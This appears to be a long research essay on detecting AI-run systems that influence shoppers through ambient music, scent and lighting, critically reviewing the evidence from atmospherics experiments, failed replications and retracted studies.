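# Detecting AI systems that steer crowds by changing their surroundings

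## What does steering a crowd through its surroundings mean?

Ambient influence means changing people's behaviour by changing the surroundings they share, rather than by addressing them. Shops do it with music, scent and lighting, and websites do it with rankings and counters that every visitor sees. Marketing researchers have studied the shop version for more than forty years. Software now runs many of these surroundings and can adjust them while people are there.

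Suppose the owner of a clothes shop installs a system that controls the music and the lights. A counter at the door records how many people come in, and the tills report sales. The system plays one kind of music for some hours and another kind for others, compares sales, and then plays more of whichever kind went with higher sales. It then tries a change in the lighting, and carries on like this for months. Customers hear music, as they would expect to in a shop. If the system works, some of them buy a little more than they otherwise would.

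The owner here is the operator, meaning whoever runs the place and sets the system's goal. The influence is non-targeted because it reaches everyone present without singling anyone out. This differs from the kind of AI influence that people usually worry about. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), for instance, defines manipulation by AI as influence designed to bypass a person's reasoning and give whoever uses the AI an advantage over "the targeted person", and describes messages tailored to each individual's values, biases and emotions. The clothes shop's system doesn't need data about individual customers, so it would work just as well if they all paid cash and left their phones at home.

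An advertisement, such as a loudspeaker announcement of a discount on coats, can reach everyone in the shop just as music does, but it addresses them, and a listener can doubt it or ignore it. A physical barrier, such as a locked door or a rope across an aisle, removes options, whereas music leaves customers free to do everything they could do before. Some cases fall in between. A layout that makes the exit hard to find is partly a barrier. A website counter showing how many people bought an item is partly a message because it conveys a fact, but an operator who changes what it shows, or how prominently, is altering a display that all visitors share.

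### The loop and its parts

An operator can choose surroundings in three ways. With a fixed design, the owner picks a playlist, perhaps with livelier music on Saturdays, and doesn't change it in response to what customers do. With a design chosen after a one-off test, the owner might play two playlists in alternate weeks and keep the one with better sales. Closed-loop steering tests continuously. The system measures the group's behaviour, changes the surroundings, measures again and keeps the changes that move the group towards the goal.

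A closed loop has four parts. The sensors, here the door counter and the tills, measure what the crowd does. The setting is whatever the system can change, here music and light. The goal is the quantity the operator wants to raise or lower. The update is the procedure that uses each result to revise the settings.

All four appear in a harmless form in *An LLM-Based Digital Twin for Optimizing Human-in-the Loop Systems* (2024), which uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) to run the air conditioning in a simulated shopping space. The sensors supply the time, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the number of people in each space, and the shoppers' votes for warmer, cooler or no change. The setting is the cooling, and the goal is to save energy while keeping shoppers comfortable. For the update, a neural network estimates how much reward each action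 will bring in each situation and corrects its estimates as results come in. The votes give the system the shoppers' own stated wishes. Much the same machinery would run the clothes shop if it used takings instead of votes and aimed for revenue instead of comfort.

The update is the easiest part to overlook. A thermostat responds to its surroundings without learning, because an engineer wrote its rule in advance. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) distinguishes ordinary feedback control, in which experts design the rule, from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the rule from operating experience. A shop system that changes the music whenever the shop fills up therefore reacts to the crowd but does not steer it in the closed-loop sense, because no step checks whether the change helped.

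Several products on the market have some of the parts. RetailNext's *Music Matters* describes a system called Brandtrack that automatically changes the tempo of a shop's music when customer flow is higher than usual. The Mumbai company Tringbox sells a system that chooses music by weather, outside temperature, time of day and day of the week (Retail4Growth, 2026), none of which is a measure of the crowd's behaviour. Qsic, which sells in-store audio, adjusts volume to the noise in the room and measures the sales lift from audio adverts. By January 2025 its network reached more than 100 million shoppers a month, according to Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *AI powered in-store audio and retail media specialist Qsic bags $25 million*.

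Joining such parts into a full loop would not be difficult, but there is little direct evidence that an operator has done so and used it to steer a crowd covertly. Nearly everything researchers know about the size of ambient effects comes from experiments in which people chose the settings and held them fixed.

### Atmospherics

Most of those experiments belong to atmospherics, the study and deliberate design of music, scent, light, colour and layout in shops and service settings. The marketing scholar Philip Kotler introduced the term in *Atmospherics as a Marketing Tool* (1973) and defined it as "the conscious designing of space to create certain effects in buyers" (as reprinted in O'Reilly's *Be a Destination*). He mainly meant emotional effects that would make a purchase more likely. "Conscious" refers to the designer, so the definition applies whether or not buyers notice the design.

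A year later the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell proposed the stimulus-organism-response model, which the field still uses. In this model, something in the environment (the stimulus) changes a person's inner state (the organism), and that state changes what the person does (the response). Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl apply the model to shops in *Calibrating 30 years of experimental research*. The stimulus is music, scent or colour. The inner state includes arousal (how stimulated a customer feels), pleasure (how much the customer is enjoying the visit) and satisfaction with the shop. The response includes intentions to buy or to come back and, in some studies, money actually spent.

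One explanation of why music might work is that people seek a level of arousal that suits them. A bored customer in a silent shop is below that level, and music makes the visit more enjoyable by bringing the customer closer to it. A closed-loop system doesn't need such a theory, because it can find a setting that works by recording settings and sales, even if nobody knows which feeling, if any, caused the effect.

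### How researchers express the size of an effect

Studies of ambient influence report their results in three different units. In an invented example that illustrates all three, café customers spend an average of £20 each without music and £22 with it.

The percentage change is 10%. Operators think in percentage changes because they convert directly into revenue, but a percentage change doesn't show how much customers differ.

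The standardised difference, d, accounts for that by dividing the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual customers' spending varies around the average. If the standard deviation is £10, d is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. If spending varied four times as widely, the same 10% rise would give a d of only 0.05.

The correlation, r, measures how closely two things are related, here whether music was playing and how much a customer spent. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. With equal numbers of customers in each condition, r equals d divided by the square root of (d² + 4), so a d of 0.2 becomes an r of about 0.1. Roschk and colleagues use this kind of conversion to put many experiments on one scale.

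No customer could detect an effect of this size in their own behaviour, but an operator can still profit from it. If spending follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen customer from the musical days outspends one from the silent days about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the music had no effect. Over a thousand customers, the café takes an extra £2,000.

Percentages also need a stated comparison. Qsic advertises "sales lifts average up to 14%" without making clear whether 14% is an average or a maximum, or what sales would have been without the system.

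### What "below awareness" means

Marketing researchers have made strong claims about how little customers notice. *The unconscious consumer* (Dijksterhuis et al., 2005) argued that people make many grocery choices unconsciously and that the environment strongly affects those choices. Such claims can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

| What the person is unaware of | In the clothes shop | How researchers test for it |
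|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | The customer does not notice that music is playing | Unprompted recall ("describe the shop"), then prompted recognition (picking the right item from several) |
| Its effect | The customer hears the music but does not think it changed what they bought | Asking what influenced the choice, first openly and then by naming the music |
| Its purpose | The customer does not know that software selected the music to raise sales | Asking what the music is for |

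Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, also called for precision, separating awareness of the trigger in the environment, of the mental process it sets off, and of the outcome. The list doesn't include awareness of purpose, which may matter most for closed-loop steering, because customers can hear the music and still have no way of knowing what the operator told the system to maximise.

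Popular fears centre on people being unaware of the stimulus itself, and much of that fear comes from a hoax. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that slogans flashed on a New Jersey cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to see, had raised popcorn sales by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1% (figures from Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*). Other researchers could not reproduce the result. In a 1962 interview, quoted in Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, Vicary conceded that the data were "too small to be meaningful", and he eventually admitted that he had invented the result.

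Even honest experiments can mislead if they test awareness badly. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), reviewed several lines of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences shape decisions. Their main criticism was of how the studies measured awareness. They argued that a good awareness test has to be reliable (unaffected by a wish to please the experimenter), relevant (about the information people actually used), immediate (given during the behaviour or straight after) and sensitive (giving people the same cues they had when they acted). A test that fails any of these criteria can miss awareness that was there and lead the experimenter to report an unconscious influence by mistake.

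Newell and Shanks's best example is a study from the 1970s in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, gave quality as their reason, and denied that position mattered. Newell and Shanks point out that people inspected the pairs from left to right. Anyone who follows the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last" will end up with the right-hand pair, and will be correct to say that they chose on quality. Position mattered only by setting the order of inspection, so the question about position failed the test of relevance, and the shoppers' denials don't show that they were ignorant of the real cause.

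The most famous experiment on social priming, the idea that incidental cues change behaviour by bringing a concept to mind, also used a weak test of awareness. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had worked through sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. When asked open questions afterwards, only one of 19 participants showed any awareness of the link between the words and the elderly. Doyen and colleagues reran the study in 2012, and the slower walking did not replicate. They also had participants choose from four pictures the type of person the words might have suggested. On this test, which picked up awareness that open questions had missed, those who had seen the words about old age showed significantly more awareness than those who had not.

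In reply to the criticism, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that poor measures limit the evidence but thought the review understated what remained. They also argued that the way the mind is built makes gaps between what people think and what they report likely. Shanks and Newell, responding in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, conceded that researchers will very likely establish unconscious influences under some conditions, but left open whether these will be trivial.

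Priming has since replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat priming experiments as closely as possible. In the 18 that included an author of the original study, the average effect was d = 0.40. In the 52 by independent teams, it was d = 0.002, and none found a significant effect in the original direction. A 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Dai and colleagues had concluded that priming is real, even after corrections for publication bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction fully repairs a biased literature. The independent replications are the better guide because they do not depend on such corrections. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that priming theorists have themselves largely abandoned the work.

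None of this rules out ambient influence. Pleasant music in a shop can affect customers without planting a concept in their minds. A customer enjoys the shop, stays longer because of it, and can truthfully say it was a nice place to be, but usually cannot say how much of that was due to the music. Shanks and Newell discuss a similar case, put to them by the psychologist Robin Hogarth. A couple enjoying a romantic dinner deny that the lighting affected them, while an experimenter who has watched many couples under dim and bright light can see that lighting makes a difference. The couple have sat under only one level of light, so they have nothing to compare it with. Customers in a steered shop also lack a comparison, but the operator can make one, as the experimenter can, because its system logs every setting alongside every sale.

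## How much does background music change what customers do?

Researchers measure the effect of background music by changing what a shop or restaurant plays, keeping everything else as constant as they can, and observing what customers do. Early studies found large effects, but most of these shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the studies.

### Tempo in shops

The best-known figure comes from the marketing researcher Ronald Milliman, who reported in 1982 that a supermarket's sales were 38.2% higher with slow music than with fast music. The experiment ran for nine weeks in a single shop. Milliman thought slow music slowed shoppers down, so they saw more of the shelves and bought more.

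Milliman also tested silence. According to *Effects of Music on Consumer Behavior*, a student review, shoppers did not walk significantly more slowly to slow music than to no music. The 38% compares slow music with fast, so it doesn't show how much a shop that plays nothing would gain by starting. The figure is also hard to believe, because it implies that a supermarket playing fast music loses about 28% of the sales it could have had with slow music, in a business where managers check sales every week.

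Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2011), in *It is all in the mix*, repeated the comparison of slow and fast music in three Swiss department stores, and also varied whether the music was in a major or minor key. Western listeners tend to hear major keys as happy and minor keys as sad. The stores sold 12% more with slow minor-key music than with fast minor-key music, but tempo made no difference when the music was in a major key. Knoferle and colleagues think their 12% is more realistic than Milliman's 38%, because Milliman did not report allowing for the weather or other outside influences.

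Even the 12% figure depends heavily on statistical adjustment. All three stores played the same music at the same time, and the experiment had only twelve test days, so each of the four playlists got one Thursday, one Friday and one Saturday. Hourly takings from 60 checkouts provide thousands of data points, but hot weather or a street festival could affect a whole day's data at once. The researchers also estimated that sales in the fourth week were about 21% lower than in the first, and they could not spread the playlists evenly over the weeks. Before they adjusted for week, weekday and weather, sales were about 8% higher with slow music in the minor key and between 4% and 5% higher in the major. After the adjustment, the difference was 12% in the minor key and there was none in the major. Because the adjustment changed the results this much, the experiment needs repeating before anyone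 relies on them.

Other shop studies have had different results. Herrington and Capella (1996), in *Effects of music in service environments*, found no observable effect of tempo or volume in a supermarket, although with 140 shoppers they could easily have missed a modest one. Shoppers who liked the music did stay longer and spend more. This is weaker evidence that music changes behavior, because an experimenter can't randomly assign liking as they can tempo, and shoppers who like the music may just be the ones who like the shop.

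Fast music seems to increase spending in crowded shops. *Lively tunes boost sales in crowded stores* (2017) summarises a six-week experiment that Knoeferle, Paus and Vossen ran in 2014 in a chain of small grocery shops in northern Europe, recording 43,676 observations of what customers bought. Spending per customer rose as a shop filled up, then fell once it became too full. Fast music offset some of that fall, raising average spending per customer by roughly 8% compared with no music, and customers bought more items rather than more expensive ones. Music made little difference when the shops had few customers. The researchers measured crowding but did not control it, so differences between people who shop at busy times and those who don't may explain part of the pattern.

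Customers spent more when slow music played in Milliman's supermarket, when slow music played in Switzerland, but only if it was also sad, and when fast music played in crowded grocery shops. The effect of tempo may really depend on the setting, but a collection of chance findings would also look like this.

### Tempo in restaurants

Milliman's second study (1986) covered 1,382 customers of one restaurant on Fridays and Saturdays over eight weeks. Dinner took an average of 56 minutes with slow music and 45 with fast, according to Changing Minds' *Faster music*. In a summary of the study, Wilson (2003) notes that customers also spent more on alcohol when the music was slow.

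Malcman, Azar and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts*, point out that Milliman ignored how many people sat at each table. They ran their own test at a busy Italian restaurant in Tel Aviv, recording 282 tables of one or two adults over several months. They randomly assigned each evening slow songs, fast songs or the restaurant's usual mixture. The slow and fast playlists both drew on the restaurant's own repertoire, and diners did not know about the experiment.

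The replication found a larger effect on time than the original study did. Diners stayed 80 minutes with slow music, 69 with the usual mixture and 57 with fast. The average bill was 207 shekels with slow music, 209 with the usual mixture and 197 with fast, and none of these differences was statistically significant. There could still be a small effect on spending. Based on the published averages and their spread, the 95% confidence interval for the slow-minus-fast difference is about −9 to +29 shekels, or roughly 5% less to 15% more with slow music. The true uncertainty is probably wider, since the analysis treats each table as a separate observation even though every table on a given evening heard the same playlist.

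A restaurant owner could profit just from music's effect on how long customers stay. The average bill divided by the average stay was about 3.4 shekels a minute per table with fast music and 2.6 with slow. When there is a queue, the restaurant earns about a third more per minute of table time with fast music, even though nobody orders more. Malcman and colleagues therefore recommend fast music for busy periods.

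Some of this influence may reach customers through the staff. Changing Minds notes that Milliman's waiters also served food faster when the music was fast. In Tel Aviv, diners tipped slightly more with fast music than with the usual playlist, once the researchers adjusted for the size of the bill. One explanation the researchers offer is that diners felt they had been served quickly. If the waiters were quicker, part of the music's apparent effect on diners came from its effect on the waiters, and a sound system might influence customers less in an automated shop with no waiters.

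Music also affected how long people stayed in a Malaysian coffee shop. In *Music to my lips*, Yeoh and Spence alternated fast and slow music there by the week and studied 400 people drinking alone. Weekend customers stayed longest when the music was slow. The study's other outcomes were ratings and intentions, such as whether people expected to buy the coffee again, so it doesn't show whether they spent more. However, Malcman and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis of music in tourism and hospitality that found no significant effect of tempo on length of stay or spending.

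### The 140-shop trial

Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025), in *Background Music in Retail*, tested how music tempo affects sales in all 140 Dutch shops of a beauty chain. They had a music company prepare playlists that differed only in tempo. For six weeks in March and April 2024, 70 shops played slow music and 70 played fast music.

The researchers balanced the two groups of shops, because tossing a coin for each shop might have put most of the busiest ones in the same group. They first sorted the shops into the retailer's four types, such as premium and high-traffic, and split each type equally between the groups (stratification). Then they redrew the allocation until the groups had almost the same average turnover in the same weeks of the previous year (re-randomisation). They had set a limit of 0.1 standard deviations for the remaining difference, and the largest difference was 0.03.

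To estimate the effect they fitted this equation to the 140 shops:

Turnover = α + β × Slow + θ × Type + γ × Past turnover + error

"Slow" is 1 for shops with slow music and 0 for shops with fast music, so β is the effect of slow music compared with fast music in shops of the same type with the same past turnover. The paper's text defines the variable the other way round, but its results table and conclusions use the definition given here. The retailer divided all its euro figures by a secret number, so the results are in indexed units.

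Slow music went with slightly lower turnover (β = −7.3, standard error 17.1, p = .67), a difference well within the range of chance. The 95% interval runs from about −41 to +26. The fitted values suggest that a high-traffic shop took around 500 units a week and most others somewhat over 200, so the data are consistent with a true effect of several percent in either direction, but not with one as large as Milliman's.

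A shop's sales last year normally predict its sales this year very well, but in this trial a shop that had sold 100 units more in the previous year sold only about 6 units more, after the equation adjusted for shop type. Something unusual in the data may explain this. At the least, controlling for past turnover reduced the noise much less than one would expect.

Krywuczky and colleagues emphasize a second result. They had predicted that slow music would work best on loyal customers, who visit often and like to browse. They looked at Member Sales Participation, which covers sales to members of the chain's loyalty scheme, and found it was 3.6 units higher in the slow-music shops (p = .013). They conclude that slow music increases sales to members.

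The p-value of .013 is less impressive given the number of outcomes tested. According to a footnote, the researchers ran similar analyses of turnover per customer and of new memberships but left them out to save space, which brings the total to at least four outcomes. If music had no effect on any of them and the four were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 19%. The simplest correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of .0125, and .013 narrowly misses it. A second analysis in the paper compares changes over time within shops and gives a similar figure (+3.7, p = .018), but it uses the same shops during the same six weeks, so it is not a second experiment. The paper also does not test the claim that members respond more than other customers, which would require comparing the effect in the two groups.

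It is also unclear whether the member measure is an amount of money or a share of sales. The paper describes it as sales attributed to members, which sounds like an amount. But high-traffic shops score lowest on it, although they sell more than twice as much as the others, and it is far less noisy than turnover. Both facts suggest a share. However, the fitted values for some types of shop exceed 100, which a plain percentage could not, so the retailer may have indexed this figure as well.

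If the member measure is a share of total sales, it can rise without any member buying more. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week, 60 of them to members. Slow music irritates a few of the other customers, who leave, and total sales fall to 96. Members still buy 60 units, but their share rises from 60% to 62.5%. The trial found that turnover fell slightly and the member measure rose, which this explanation fits as well as the published one does. The safest reading is that choosing slow over fast music made no detectable difference to the chain's sales.

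### Music that fits the brand

Companies that sell playlists to shops put more weight on fit than on tempo, meaning that the songs suit the image a business wants to project. The main evidence is a trial in 16 Stockholm-area restaurants of a fast-food chain. In *Effects of Brand-Fit Music on Consumer Behavior*, Daunfeldt, Rudholm and Sporre (2017) found that a playlist of brand-fit songs raised revenue by 9.1% compared with music that did not fit the brand.

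The researchers confirmed to Fox News, for *Too much Ed Sheeran bad for restaurant business, says study*, that the trial lasted five months and had four conditions. These were silence; a selection from Spotify's thousand most popular songs in Sweden, chosen without regard to the brand; only popular songs that suited the brand; and a mix of popular songs and a larger number of obscure ones, all suited to the brand. Soundtrack Your Brand, the music company involved, publishes enough of the differences between these conditions to work out how each compared with silence.

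| What the restaurants played | Sales, with silence set at 100 |
|---|---|
| Popular songs chosen without regard to the brand | 95.7 |
| Popular songs that fit the brand | about 101 |
| Popular and obscure songs that fit the brand | about 104 |

The 9.1% is the difference between the top and bottom rows. Nearly half of it arises because the unselected hits did worse than no music. A restaurant that had been silent would have gained about 4% from the best playlist and almost nothing from brand-fit hits. The best playlist both fits the brand better than the unselected hits and contains fewer well-known songs. Switching from unselected hits to brand-fit hits accounts for about 5 points of the difference, and replacing most of those hits with obscure songs accounts for the rest.

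Two of the same researchers later focused on familiarity. *Distraction and consumer behavior* (Daunfeldt, Poppius and Rudholm, 2019) also reports on 16 fast-food restaurants over five months, quite possibly the same trial. They found that familiar music cut revenue by more than 4% compared with similar but unfamiliar music. They argue that a familiar song distracts customers from the menu, so they consider fewer things to buy. An operator following this theory would choose music differently from one following the brand-fit theory.

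Soundtrack Your Brand, which sells selected playlists to businesses, had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. The experiment ran on its streaming platform and used its method of choosing songs. Quartz's *The right music in a restaurant can make you linger for dessert* noted this interest and reported that the company had released the study itself. HUI Research's *Musikens effekter på konsumenternas beteende* (2017), a review of research on music and consumers, states openly that the researchers' employer at the time also had a continuing partnership with the company. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone treats 9.1% as established. The 1.8 million purchases are also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they came from only 16 restaurants and everyone in a restaurant hears the same playlist.

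The same company advertises a 37% rise in sales at the clothing chain Gant when brand-fit music replaced random music, based on about 600 observations and 200 questionnaires. Customers stayed only 1.6% longer. The sales increase is almost as large as Milliman's, but spending in a clothes shop varies so much that a sample this small is weak evidence for it.

A more careful trial with the company's software took place in eight Filippa K fashion shops in Stockholm. Daunfeldt, Moradi and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of employees' opportunities to influence in-store music on sales*, randomly assigned the shops to two groups for 56 weeks. Sales were 6% lower on average in the group where staff could influence the music through an app. The staff preferred intense songs and changed them often, and the researchers attribute the lower sales to music that suited the employees better than the brand.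 But staff who often used the app may also have paid less attention to customers, and with only eight shops, one shop's bad year could shift the average.

### French music and French wine

In *The influence of in-store music on wine selections* (1999), Adrian North, David Hargreaves and Jennifer McKendrick asked whether music changes what people choose, rather than how much they buy, as the studies so far had asked. They set out four French and four German wines in a British supermarket, marked them with national flags, and played stereotypically French or German music from the display. They alternated the two kinds of music by day over two weeks and, as Browne (1997) reported in *Chardonnay Chauvinism*, swapped the positions of the wines halfway through.

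The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* reports that customers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German while French music was playing, and 12 French and 22 German while German music was playing. Customers could hear the music, so the result has little to do with subliminal advertising, though the article said it lent that practice new legitimacy. But they may not have known that the music affected them. Of 44 shoppers who agreed to answer questions after paying, only 6 thought it had influenced their choice, according to Spence's *Wine psychology* (2020).

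Some of the other 38 were right that the music made no difference to them. French wine made up 83% of the bottles sold on French-music days and 35% on German-music days. If these figures are taken at face value, the music changed the choice for about half of the bottles. The rest would have been bought anyway, for example by shoppers who always buy Riesling.

Eighty-two bottles is also a small sample, as Spence points out. Shoppers often buy several bottles at a time, so there were probably fewer than 82 separate decisions, and each kind of music was played on only a few days. North and colleagues argued that French music makes shoppers think of France and so makes them more likely to pick French wine. This is a form of priming, and independent teams have mostly failed to replicate other priming effects, which is another reason for caution.

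This effect also failed to replicate. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) reports a replication with 435 visitors to a wine shop, which found that the type of music had no significant effect on what they bought. Part of the difference may be that customers of a specialist shop arrive with firmer ideas than people passing a supermarket display. But the original effect was enormous, and unless very few of the 435 bought anything, an effect close to that size should have been easy to detect. Spence also mentions a more recent neuroscience study that did find an effect of musical genre on wine selection. A laboratory result like that can show that people associate certain music with certain wines, but it is weak evidence about sales in a shop.

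Charles Areni and David Kim reported in 1993 that customers in another wine shop spent more when it played classical music than when it played chart hits. Their finding concerns a different mechanism, in which the music leads customers to think an expensive bottle would suit the occasion, so the failed replication of the national-music effect does not count directly against it.

### What size of effect is credible?

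A reasonable estimate of the effect on total sales is between zero and about 5%, whether comparing two ordinary playlists or music with silence. The lower end comes from the Dutch trial, which covered 140 shops and had the most careful method of assigning music to them. The upper end comes from Stockholm, where sales were about 4% higher with the best playlist than with silence, in a study whose commercial partner wanted it to succeed. Although 37% and 38% are too high to plan around, effects above 5% may occur in particular conditions. The 8% figure for fast music, for example, applies only when a shop is crowded, so the effect on a whole week's sales would be smaller.

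The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. These studies would not let an operator predict with confidence which playlist will sell more in a given shop, and a poor choice can apparently lead to lower sales than playing no music.

In restaurants, music changes how long customers stay more easily than how much they spend. Slow music lengthened dinner by about a quarter compared with fast music in Milliman's restaurant, and by 40% in Tel Aviv. Each study covered only one restaurant, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other places. But the Tel Aviv team set out to check Milliman's result nearly forty years later, in another country, and also found that diners stayed longer with slow music.

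## How reliable is the evidence on scent, colour and store atmosphere as a whole?

The results of experiments on scent and colour conflict at least as much as those on music. A 2017 meta-analysis by Roschk and colleagues pooled 135 effects from 66 studies of music, scent and colour, with 15,621 participants. The average effects were small, and there are good reasons to think the true effects are even smaller.

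### What the pooled experiments show

The meta-analysis compares places that had music or scent with places that did not. Every place has some colour, so for colour it compares warm colours, such as red and orange, with cool ones, such as blue and green. The table gives the average correlation r for each outcome. For colour, a negative r means that cool colours scored higher.

| Outcome | Music | Scent | Warm rather than cool colours |
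|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | .042 (not significant) | .079 | .157 |
| Pleasure | .098 | .093 | .031 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | .226 | .183 | −.254 |
| Behavioural intentions | .130 | .054 | −.057 (not significant) |

The bottom row matters most to an operator. For music, an r of .130 equals a d of 0.26, and squaring r shows that music accounts for 1.7% of the variation in people's intentions. For scent, d is 0.11 and the share is 0.3%. If intentions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from a scented shop has stronger intentions than one from an unscented shop about 53% of the time.

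These figures are weak evidence about sales. Of the 135 effects, 88 are on ratings of feelings or satisfaction. The other 47 are on "behavioural intentions", which mix stated plans with actual spending. A customer who likes the smell of a shop may tick a higher number for "I would come back" and never return. Roschk and colleagues also made a standard upward adjustment to the correlations to allow for random error in the questionnaires, so the figures estimate what the correlations would be if the outcomes were measured perfectly.

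In the invented café, where a d of 0.2 meant 10% more spending, a d of 0.26 would mean roughly 13% more. The best trials of music in real shops and restaurants point to an increase of between zero and about 5%. The gap probably exists both because people's ratings respond to music more than their spending does and because the pooled average is too high.

The results also vary widely around the averages. Correlations between scent and intentions ranged from −.154 in one study to .458 in another. Meta-analysts test such variation with a statistic called Q, which was 49 for the 21 scent studies. It would have been about 20 if the studies were all measuring the same true effect and differed only by chance. Scent may help in some shops and do nothing or harm in others, or some of the studies may be wrong. Either way, the average doesn't predict what would happen in a particular shop.

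Roschk and colleagues tried to explain the variation by splitting the studies into groups. They found, for example, that scent gave more pleasure in samples with a higher proportion of women. But only seven of their nearly fifty comparisons were significant. They reported one-sided p-values, which are half the usual size, even where they had not predicted a direction. Chance alone could produce up to about five significant results under those conditions, so an operator shouldn't build a policy on any one of the seven.

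The evidence on colour is the thinnest. Nearly all of it comes from imagined shops, laboratory rooms and web pages. For each of the four outcomes, only one colour experiment took place in a real shop or service setting, and the meta-analysis reports a correlation of .000 for the one that measured intentions or buying. The finding that cool colours leave people more satisfied is fairly consistent, but it rests on seven studies.

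In 1999 the marketing researchers Paula Bone and Pam Ellen reviewed the research on scent and called counting on its effects "an unwise strategy at this point in time". Roschk and colleagues think their results overturn that verdict and that scent is now a reliable way to improve the shopping experience. Their claim is plausible if "experience" means how pleasant people find a shop, but the 1999 warning still looks right as advice about revenue.

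### Two trials of chocolate scent

Sales are a harder test than ratings, and researchers have run nearly the same experiment on sales in two bookshops. In 2013 Lieve Doucé and colleagues reported a ten-day trial in a Belgian chain bookshop, where total sales were 5.07% higher when the shop smelled of chocolate. The popular press and trade publications repeated the figure widely.

McGrath, Aronow and Shotwell (2016), in *Chocolate scents and product sales*, repeated the trial over 31 days in an independent Canadian bookshop with a café. They chose at random, with even odds, whether to scent the shop each day, and none of the staff except the owners knew about the experiment. When they asked 15 customers about the shop's atmosphere, six mentioned a scent unprompted, and all but one could detect it once asked, so the scent was strong enough to notice.

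After adjusting for the day of the week and the trend over the month, the researchers estimated that scent raised sales by 2.7 Canadian dollars a day, or about 0.5% of the average 593.5 dollars without it. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, was 41.7 dollars, or 7% of sales. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall in sales of about 13% to a rise of about 14%.

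The Canadian trial found no significant effect, but it does not contradict the Belgian one, because a true effect of 5% lies well inside its confidence interval. The trial's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would find 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 117 dollars a day (20% of sales). If chocolate scent raised sales by 5.07%, a trial of this size would reach significance only about one time in nine. The shop would have needed around 470 days of testing to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a small effect, and add that smells from the café may already have been affecting customers the way the chocolate scent was meant to.

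The Belgian result is no more reliable. Doucé and colleagues gave no measure of uncertainty for their sales figures, but we can guess it from McGrath and colleagues' description. The Belgian shop had about 100 customers a day and the Canadian one 21, so the trials covered roughly 1,000 and 650 customers respectively. If precision depends mainly on the number of customers, the Belgian standard error was between 5% and 6%, which is larger than the effect.

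The Canadian data also show how easily a 5% gain can appear by accident. Sales were 36.6 dollars (6.4%) higher on scented days before any adjustment, but nearly all of that difference disappeared once McGrath and colleagues allowed for the day of the week and the trend. If they had published only the unadjusted percentage, it would have looked like a successful replication.

The Belgian figures for particular kinds of book are harder to interpret. Sales rose by 40% for cookery books and romances, which the researchers thought went well with chocolate, and by 22% for history and crime, which they thought did not. The shop's total sales rose by only 5%, so if these four genres made up more than about a quarter of sales, everything else must have sold worse on scented days. In an earlier experiment in three bookshops, Schifferstein and Blok found that a matching scent did not raise magazine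 sales and a mismatched one did not lower them.

Repeat experiments like the Canadian one are rare. McGrath and colleagues knew of only one other published replication on ambient scent, a shopping-mall study by Teller and Dennis. In their review, *The Effect of Ambient Scent on Consumers’ Perception, Emotions and Behaviour* (2012), Teller and Dennis also complained of ambiguous findings and poor measurement.

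### The Guéguen case

Some of the pooled results may have a more serious problem than small samples. Nicolas Guéguen, a marketing professor at the Université de Bretagne-Sud in France, co-authored two of the scent studies in the meta-analysis, one in a restaurant and one in a florist's shop. Other researchers have disputed his field experiments for years.

The main critics are Nick Brown and James Heathers, who look for errors in published data. In a post, Brown and Heathers (2017) pointed to very large effects from trivial changes and to procedures that seemed hard to carry out. In one study, all 500 young women whom researchers stopped in the street agreed to give their age, and all were between 18 and 25. In another, 99 assistants breath-tested 1,965 people leaving bars, but the paper did not mention funding.

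Brown and Heathers also check whether reported averages are arithmetically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.48 must be wrong. A journal retracted one of Guéguen's papers in 2022 because four of the eight combinations of averages and standard deviations in a table could not have occurred.

Guéguen's main defence, according to Brown (2020), was that he had naively trusted his students to do good fieldwork. His university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, but journals have since retracted several of his papers. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* reports at least four retractions before February 2025, when *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five more papers. Its editors cited implausible methods, missing ethics approval and data that were implausible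 or wrongly analysed. Other papers carry an expression of concern, which means the editors doubt a paper but have not withdrawn it. Brown (2024), in *The return of Nicolas Guéguen, part deux*, counted ten of these as of August 2024.

The eight retracted papers that Retraction Watch describes deal with guitar cases, high heels, red clothing, hitchhiking, touch and eye contact, and none is about ambient scent or background music. Even the one in the journal *Psychology of Music* tested whether women were more likely to give their phone number to a man carrying a guitar case. The paper closest to ambient influence is a 2011 study of how flowers affect attraction. It is one of four papers for which the journal *Social Influence* announced expressions of concern in 2024, Retraction Watch reported.

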